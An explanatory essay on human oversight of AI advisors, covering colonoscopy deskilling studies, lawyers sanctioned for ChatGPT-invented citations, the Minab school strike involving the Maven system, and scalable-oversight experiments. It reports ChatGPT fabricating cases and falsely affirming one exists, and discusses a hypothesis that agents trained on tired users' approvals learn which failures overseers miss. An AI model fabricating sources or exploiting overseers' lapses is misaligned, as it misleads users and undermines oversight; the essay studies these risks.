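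In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue for a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing folds of the bowel where growths can hide. This could well happen, but it should then improve results when the AI is on, and the Polish detection rates show no such improvement. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

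### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest later test is Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

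For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so it does not rule out a moderate loss. A proportional fall as large as the Polish one would have brought the rate down to about 22%, just outside that range. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also excluded the smallest polyps, and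 some of its less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre who continued to use AI for three years after the centre installed it in half its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI. Three years of ordinary experience could also have improved the doctors' performance enough to hide some loss of skill.

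A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese study found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Another possible explanation is that the rooms without AI received sicker patients, since the study did not assign patients to rooms at random.

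The little evidence available goes against the expectation that trainees would suffer most because they might never acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained without it, but they studied only six people.

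The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the medical literature up to August 2026, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large any harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not show that AI generally makes experienced doctors lose their skill.

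### Whether overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the much broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

An AI agent repeatedly requests its user's permission as it edits files or runs programs, and it produces plans and text faster than she can read them. After enough requests, she starts approving them without paying close attention, which software developers call approval fatigue. The agent also does work she used to do herself, so she gets out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when she has to take over.

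Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop, which arises because developers often train and evaluate their systems on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, developers will count those approvals as successes. Further training may then favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which are harder to check. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to overlook. As with the false drug labels, people's reliance on the system produces data that make it look better than it is. Unlike the labels, which stayed the same, an agent would change as its developers used the misleading data to build the next version.

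Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. There is good evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people check less carefully while an advisor is handling a task. They cite a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The experiments with pilots and plant operators found similar lapses.

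The claim that people lose the underlying skill has less support. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish study as evidence for it, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no such loss. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot had less connectivity between brain regions, but this may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' own first answers stayed about as accurate as before while the AI got worse, although a single session is too short to test for lasting loss.

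But colonoscopy may be too mild a test of their claim. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and inspects the bowel, so she keeps practising nearly the whole task. A programmer who lets an agent write all her code gets far less practice and could lose much more skill than the doctors in Norway or Poland, though the colonoscopy studies cannot show how much.

They also measured the effect of using AI rather than overseeing it. A programmer who checks an agent's code closely for mistakes is practicing much of the skill she needs. If she loses that skill, it is more likely because she has stopped checking. The feedback loop is also still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. This makes the loop plausible, but it does not show that approvals from tired supervisors have made any agent harder to oversee.

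Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate what it finds, while an agent asks her to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Whether people adapt probably also depends on whether they find out about the errors. The operators in Berlin were less likely to be misled after they had seen the aid fail once, but a user who never discovers what she wrongly approved has no failure to learn from.

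### Practice without the AI, and how to tell whether it works

The most obvious remedy for skill loss is regular work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues want users to do the task themselves from time to time, and van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

The Polish figures are a problem for this remedy. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent that. This may be because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma when working without AI does not find out that she missed it. She might learn more from recorded examinations in which the adenomas are already known, because she could see at once what she had missed.

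If she practiced on recordings, she would also spare patients the added risk of a missed adenoma. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. If the AI caused the difference, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about five more of every 100 patients.

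Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This could reveal a decline hidden in the combined figures, but a hospital would need roughly 800 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. It could reach that number for a whole department but rarely for one doctor. A set of recordings with known answers would give a clearer result from fewer cases, since every recording could contain something to find.

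An audit of this kind still measures how well a doctor works when the AI is off. A more direct test of whether she can catch a failing advisor would measure how often she finds adenomas that the AI fails to mark while it is running. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers of agents in a similar way, by planting known errors in the agent's output. If an overseer misses the errors, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. The method tests only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

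Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent. These records are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a reviewer may speed up through experience as well as carelessness, and may disagree less because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the measures may stop being informative once people have a reason to aim for them. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave the page open longer without reading it.

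## Lawyers who filed invented citations they could have looked up

A lawyer can check a chatbot's list of precedents more easily than a doctor can check a diagnosis. A citation gives the volume and page of a published decision, so the lawyer can type it into a legal database and see in about a minute whether the case exists. American federal courts require her to make a reasonable inquiry before she signs a brief. Hundreds of lawyers have still filed briefs that rely on cases no court ever decided.

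### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents that would extend the deadline. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the firm's research subscription gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his argument, and it invented them.

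Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in the firm's database, but could not find the full text of one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only after the judge asked for copies. He said he had thought a case he could not find might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access, and that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one.

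A failed search in an incomplete database is weak evidence, much like the empty radar screen that Petrov's colleagues reported in 1983. But Schwartz could easily have got better evidence by looking for *Varghese*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision, on the free websites he knew of that display published decisions.

Avianca's lawyers tried to read the cases so they could respond to them. Two weeks after the brief, they told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed the accompanying affidavit. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a wrongful-death claim turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".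 A lawyer who read the excerpt closely would have had reason to doubt it even without searching a database.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. He first suggested to the court that this answer had reassured him, but later said it had confirmed his suspicions. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

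The lawyers admitted the truth only on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning. Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He added that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth soon after the first challenge.

### What the count of court decisions leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 worldwide (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

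Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a decision only if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. He makes an exception for some decisions in which a judge discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. The count therefore leaves out accusations that no judge ruled on, errors that nobody noticed, and invented cases that lawyers caught and deleted before filing.

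Nobody can say how well lawyers check without knowing how many of their drafts contained cases invented by AI. Suppose lawyers let invented cases through in 800 briefs. If AI had put invented cases into 20,000 drafts, lawyers caught the problem in 96% of them, but if it had done so in only 1,000, they caught it in 20%. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* calculates that there is one documented case for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, but that figure includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

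Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were many more cases than he had recorded (MPR News, 2025). He now says there are not that many, "all things considered". Both statements could be true, because many unrecorded cases could still be a small share of the enormous number of filings courts handle.

### Who had signed, and who found the error

Bigger firms with more reviewers have not always done better than Schwartz and LoDuca. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 prison case in Alabama, lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow filed two motions containing five citations that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) reports that the firm had an AI committee and written AI policies. Legal AI Governance, an online tracker, dates the policy to June 2023, the month of Castel's ruling, and reports that it required written approval and independent verification.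 One partner used ChatGPT without verifying the results, and two other lawyers also put their names to the motions.

The opposing side objected that the citations looked fabricated only three days after Butler Snow filed one of the motions. The judge, Anna Manasco, then checked them herself, according to EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six of them, four in the city's filings and two in the plaintiff's. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs with AI and verified nothing, and a local lawyer whose signature also appeared on them. Neither local lawyer had read the briefs or knew their co-counsel was using AI. All four lawyers learned of the fake cases when the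 judge ordered them to explain.

The lawyers in *Withers* had as much reason to check the citations as Avianca's lawyers did. The plaintiff's lawyer replied to a brief that contained an invented case, but she drafted her reply with AI. If she had written it herself, she would probably have tried to read the cases the city cited. A lawyer who uses AI to answer an AI-written brief may never look up the cases it cites.

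A third lawyer relied on AI for the checking as well. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He told the court that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself (Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026)). Another lawyer in the case reported him. The defence lawyer's response to the judge's order contained another false citation, and so did his next brief.

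Judges make these errors too. A revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites an April 2026 tally that includes 16 judges, 509 lawyers and 803 people without lawyers. A losing party has a strong reason to look up the cases in a judge's order. But if neither party does, the order takes effect, and no later reader is responsible for catching the mistake.

### Why an opponent is a better check than a colleague

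LoDuca and the local lawyers in Mississippi resemble the co-pilots in Skitka's experiments, who shared responsibility for the instruments but did not help their crews catch more errors. A colleague who signs a brief assumes that its author has done the research, and finding a problem means more work for both of them. An opponent starts by assuming that the brief is wrong somewhere, and gains if it is. She may also be paid for finding the error. The lawyer who reported the *Flycatcher* citations was awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes another case in which the court awarded fees to the lawyer who had dealt with the false citations. The court also let the other side refile its motion only if it removed the fake cases and did not replace them.

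An opposing lawyer can catch invented citations without checking every one. If she had checked five of the 60 citations in the *Flycatcher* brief at random, she would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 14 invented ones, which would have been reason enough to check the rest. If only one had been invented, her chance would have been 8%. As AI models invent fewer cases, spot checks will therefore miss a larger share of the briefs that still contain one.

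Opposing lawyers sometimes miss invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only when the court demanded an explanation. A judge in another case, *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, urged lawyers to be more diligent in reporting such errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. A peer reviewer can look up a reference as easily as opposing counsel can look up a case, but usually gains nothing by doing so. Yin looked for errors that everyone else had missed, while Charlotin records only those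 that a court has dealt with, so the comparison between journals and courts is suggestive at best, and nobody knows how much better the courts are doing.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

A brief can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. Looking up the citation will not reveal this, because the case exists, so somebody has to read it. If a lookup takes one minute and a reading takes ten, a brief with 60 citations takes an hour to check for invented cases and ten hours to check for misdescribed ones.

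Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, since the analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed. In *Withers*, for example, the judge's first order was about cases that did not exist. When the plaintiff's local lawyer then had every citation in their side's filings checked, the review also found misstatements of law and a fake quotation.

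AI can help with this kind of checking, though less than with invented cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI models to find them using legal databases and the web. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, found every non-existent case but only 84% of the misdescribed ones, according to the researchers' summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* It also raised many false alarms, with roughly six in ten of the passages it flagged not among the planted errors. Half the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of its warnings there would be false.

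Even when an opponent reads the case and objects, the judge may see an ordinary disagreement about what it means. Lawyers have always stretched precedents in their clients' favour, and it takes judgement to say when a generous reading becomes a false one. A lawyer who cites an invented case can't defend the citation as a generous reading.

Some errors help the opponent, who then has no reason to mention them. In tests of AI-written briefs that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only the client's own lawyer, who trusted the AI, has a motive to catch these errors.

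### Whether sanctions and new rules have helped

Judges have imposed much harsher penalties since *Mata*. Manasco wrote that fabricated citations called for more than "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common" (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*). She removed the three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge in *Withers* removed all four lawyers, barred two from her district for two years and imposed $8,000 in fines, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). In *Flycatcher*, the client lost the case by default because of his lawyer's conduct.

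The number of cases kept rising for a long time anyway. Legal Reader reports 526 American cases in all of 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. One of the *Withers* lawyers filed more invented citations in a bankruptcy court two months after apologising at her sanctions hearing, though the judge had not yet punished her.

The number of new cases worldwide has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in little more than half of the fourth. Charlotin dates cases by the court's decision, which can come many months after the brief, so some of the decline reflects what lawyers did in 2025.

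Charlotin attributes the fall in cases mostly to better AI tools. This is plausible, but the evidence on the tools is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The earliest models invented about 25% of their citations, the best model of 2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. A more recent analysis found that the newest models almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. If the same is true of legal citations, the number of cases could fall without lawyers checking any more carefully. The fall is therefore not evidence that sanctions have worked, though fear of them may have contributed.

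New verification rules are too recent to judge. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings (*Commit or Abstain?* (2026)). Both proposals would make an existing duty more explicit, but the Butler Snow lawyers filed invented citations even though their own firm already had an explicit rule.

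Sanctions can still influence what lawyers do after an error. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that delay, concealment and shifting the blame often affected how severe the punishment was. A lawyer who knows this has a reason to withdraw a bad citation as soon as an opponent questions it. Doing so would have saved Schwartz and LoDuca most of their trouble.

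Liu and colleagues would rather have courts screen citations automatically when a brief arrives, so that no one has to become suspicious before a check is made. A database lookup would be independent of the AI that wrote the brief, but it needs a complete database. In their test, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a large free archive of American decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrongly flagged 66% of these as invented, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. In Canada, where one free site covers courts across the country, a tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

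## The Minab school strike and imagery that was not consulted

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The American officers choosing targets had worked from a database that was years out of date. It still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. The school building had once belonged to the base, but commercially available satellite images showed that a barrier had separated the two for years.

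### Where the accounts come from

The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in March that a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, would investigate. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has still not published any findings. The investigator reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Centcom had held it since, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November,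 after the elections, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on *The Atlantic*.

What the public knows about the decision therefore comes from unnamed officials, mostly through three news organisations. The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings in March. In July, CNN spoke to three people familiar with the targeting. In September, Bloomberg published interviews with officials involved in the investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some people may have spoken to more than one news organisation, so agreement between the accounts may not be independent confirmation.

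Reported death tolls also differ. According to EconoTimes, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News, Amnesty International reported 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

### What the images showed, and who knew

According to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which summarises CNN's July report, the school building and the base formed one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the pupils had their own entrance; surveillance in December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard. The New York Times reviewed satellite images itself and found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

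Outsiders worked out the likely mistake within days. On 4 March, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to suggest that the military had relied on outdated targeting information. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But these journalists already knew which building to examine and that it was a school, while a planner with more than a thousand sites to review knew neither.

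One American analyst noticed the changes without such a hint. In 2019 the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached the people who approved the strike seven years later. Like the recruiter who sees only the software's shortlist, they could not tell from their screens that a relevant document was missing.

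They did reportedly have a more general warning. The Pentagon keeps target records in an old database called MIDB and in MARS, an AI-based platform that will eventually replace it. Both indicated that the intelligence on Iranian targets needed updating before use, IBTimes UK reports. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency". One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

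A commander could learn from the warning that a record was old, but not that the building was now a school. If most Iranian records carried the same warning, it would not have distinguished Minab from the other sites. The commander could still have ordered a new check of the site or left it off the first day's list.

It is less clear whether anybody looked at a picture of the site before approving the strike. The Free Press Journal, summarising Bloomberg and an earlier New York Times report, says that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown it, because commercial pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and play markings. The military's images may have been older than reported or too poor to show these details. Somebody may also have looked at them and not recognised a school, which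 is closer to Semafor's report that officials failed to recognise "subtle changes" in the imagery.

### What Maven did and what its users expected

The AI advisor in this case was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon computer vision project and now combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it replaces eight or nine separate systems, so an officer can identify a target and choose the weapons to attack it on the same screen.

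Before the war, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, still under its old classification as an IRGC facility. Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target fit the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took minutes. People then had to review the recommendations. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

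Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers identify points of interest. The school's military label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, and neither account attributes the label to Claude.

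Some Centcom staff nevertheless expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. Why they expected this is unclear. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Staff likely expected it because a system that gathers 150 sources appears to have compared them, when it may only have displayed them together. An officer who saw Minab among the recommendations could have wrongly assumed that its record had been checked.

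If so, the staff made both kinds of automation bias mistake. They followed a wrong recommendation, and they took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. Training helped only with the first kind in Skitka's experiments, and telling the staff to be more sceptical of recommendations might have had the same limit.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the error, the Los Angeles Times reports. Based on what officials have disclosed, this may well be right. But a program that works as designed can still give corrupted advice if its inputs are wrong. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person quoted in the newspaper. This suggests that Maven could not do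 this in February, at least not in the same way, and that the staff were relying on a feature that did not yet exist.

### Which of the five conditions failed

Satellite photographs offered independent evidence, because an error in the database could not change them. But a planner who checked Maven's recommendation against the target record behind it would have found the same wrong label. She needed a new image that did not depend on the database, much as a missile-warning officer needs a second kind of sensor. The New York Times reports that when the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with satellite pictures.

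Most accounts place the failure at the second condition, because the people deciding apparently did not look at recent imagery. Whether recognition also failed depends on what the older images showed, which is unresolved. Lack of confidence played little part, since no account describes an officer who saw a school and then deferred to Maven.

The commanders dismissed a correct automated warning from their own databases. They could do so because they had the power to override it, which people who defend AI advisors count as a protection.

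Having many reviewers did not help either. A target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but each can assume someone earlier has verified the record. Something similar happened in 1999, when the CIA relied on outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people.

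### Whether there was time to check

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the demand for such an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. The missile-warning officers of 1979 had minutes because they thought an enemy had already fired, whereas the United States chose when to start in 2026. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in response to an attack, according to The Free Press Journal.

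A rough calculation suggests that a basic check was feasible. If planners had 3,000 candidate sites and an analyst needed an hour to compare each site's record with a recent image, fifty analysts working ten hours a day would finish in six days. These figures are invented, but The New York Times reports that the DIA and the imagery agency have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military commands.

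Those analysts, though, first updated the records of mobile missile sites and aircraft that threatened American forces, and the bombing began before they had got through the rest. This order made military sense because a missile launcher moves, so an old record of its position is useless, while a building stays at the same coordinates. But a building's use can change, and then an old record will guide a missile accurately to the wrong people. To protect civilians, analysts would also have had to prioritize fixed sites with very old records, such as Minab.

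Maven may have made the shortage of time worse. It let staff assemble target lists much faster, but someone had to look at new evidence to check whether a building was still a naval facility. If planners can nominate targets ten times as fast but can't verify them any faster, they must either let most of the list wait or attack sites that nobody has verified. But a slower process might not have spared the school, because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list and its base in Minab could have been an early target even if the list had been much shorter.

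### Cuts to the staff who looked for civilians

Until 2025 the Pentagon had teams that looked for civilians near targets. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They worked with commanders on target planning and helped verify that targets were military sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). Hegseth cut their staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign, Straight Arrow News reports, citing ProPublica.

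Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so rehiring staff would not by itself have given the team the site to review.

The cuts still reduced the time available to review each target. If 1,000 targets had to be examined in ten working days, ten people would each have had ten a day, while one person would have had 100 a day, with less than five minutes for each.

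A civilian-harm team maps the people and buildings around a target, while a targeting officer asks whether a site serves the operation's aims. Even a full team might have missed the school if it had relied on the same database, but someone looking for schools is more likely to notice one than someone expecting a naval base. Expectation seems to have misled some of the students in Berlin in the same way.

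### How much of the blame belongs to the AI

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor argues that an AI system would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts.

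These views partly answer different questions. Human and database errors explain why the school was labelled as military. Reliance on Maven may explain why nobody corrected the label, but commanders who ignored explicit warnings about old data might have gone ahead with any software or none. The Belgrade strike also shows that the same failure can happen without an AI advisor. On the present evidence, this was chiefly a human and database failure, and Maven probably made it easier by speeding up work on the target list and giving some staff a reason not to check. The full report could change that judgement, especially if it shows what officers saw on their screens.

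International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, although its report is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the duty to take all feasible precautions applies even if nobody meant to hit a school.

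"Feasible" is difficult to apply because commanders can say that they had no time. That defence is weaker when their own side set the deadline. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses Minab to examine how AI targeting systems shift cognitive functions in military decisions. Officers who leave verification to a program need at least to know that the program does it.

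### What has changed since the strike

Palantir's new function has already caught some anomalies, according to the person who described it to Bloomberg. It could be an improvement if it compares each record with recent images. If it checks only the records already in Maven, it would miss a note like the one from 2019, which sat in a separate system. The function also gives staff more reason to expect Maven to do the checking, so they may look at the imagery even less.

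Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Centcom "locked down" the results and let only a handful of officials see them, according to Cohen's sources. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have learned from them. The DIA usually reviews the imagery and other intelligence in depth after a major strike, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked it to do so. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

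## People who checked a chatbot's answers by their own research

The planners who approved the Minab strike were in a hurry and apparently did not look at recent photographs of the site. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people under much easier conditions. In their main experiment, participants had about 20 minutes per question, could search the internet, and knew from the start that the AI advisor was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

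The work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### Questioning a model that was right three times in four

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The advisor was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers chose the questions so that it answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants guessed an answer, questioned the model for about seven minutes, and then answered again. They were not allowed to consult any other source.

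Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own, little better than tossing a coin. After the conversation they got 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer.

When that direct answer was wrong, participants still ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, however, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues read the transcripts and found 40 cases, about one in five of the 192, in which the participant had, through questioning, got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies.

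Half the participants also read two arguments that the model had written beforehand, one for each answer. When the model's direct answer was wrong, they did better than the other half. Reading the case for the other answer gives a supervisor something to weigh against the advice. It also shows her that at least one argument must be flawed, because only one answer can be right. But this comparison was not part of the original analysis plan, and the two groups' overall accuracy (73% and 69%) did not differ significantly.

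A later experiment with a stronger model supports the idea. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve with a single advisor that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Reading both sides helped people, but they were still unreliable, since 57.6% is only modestly better than a coin toss.

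### Twenty minutes of research on each question

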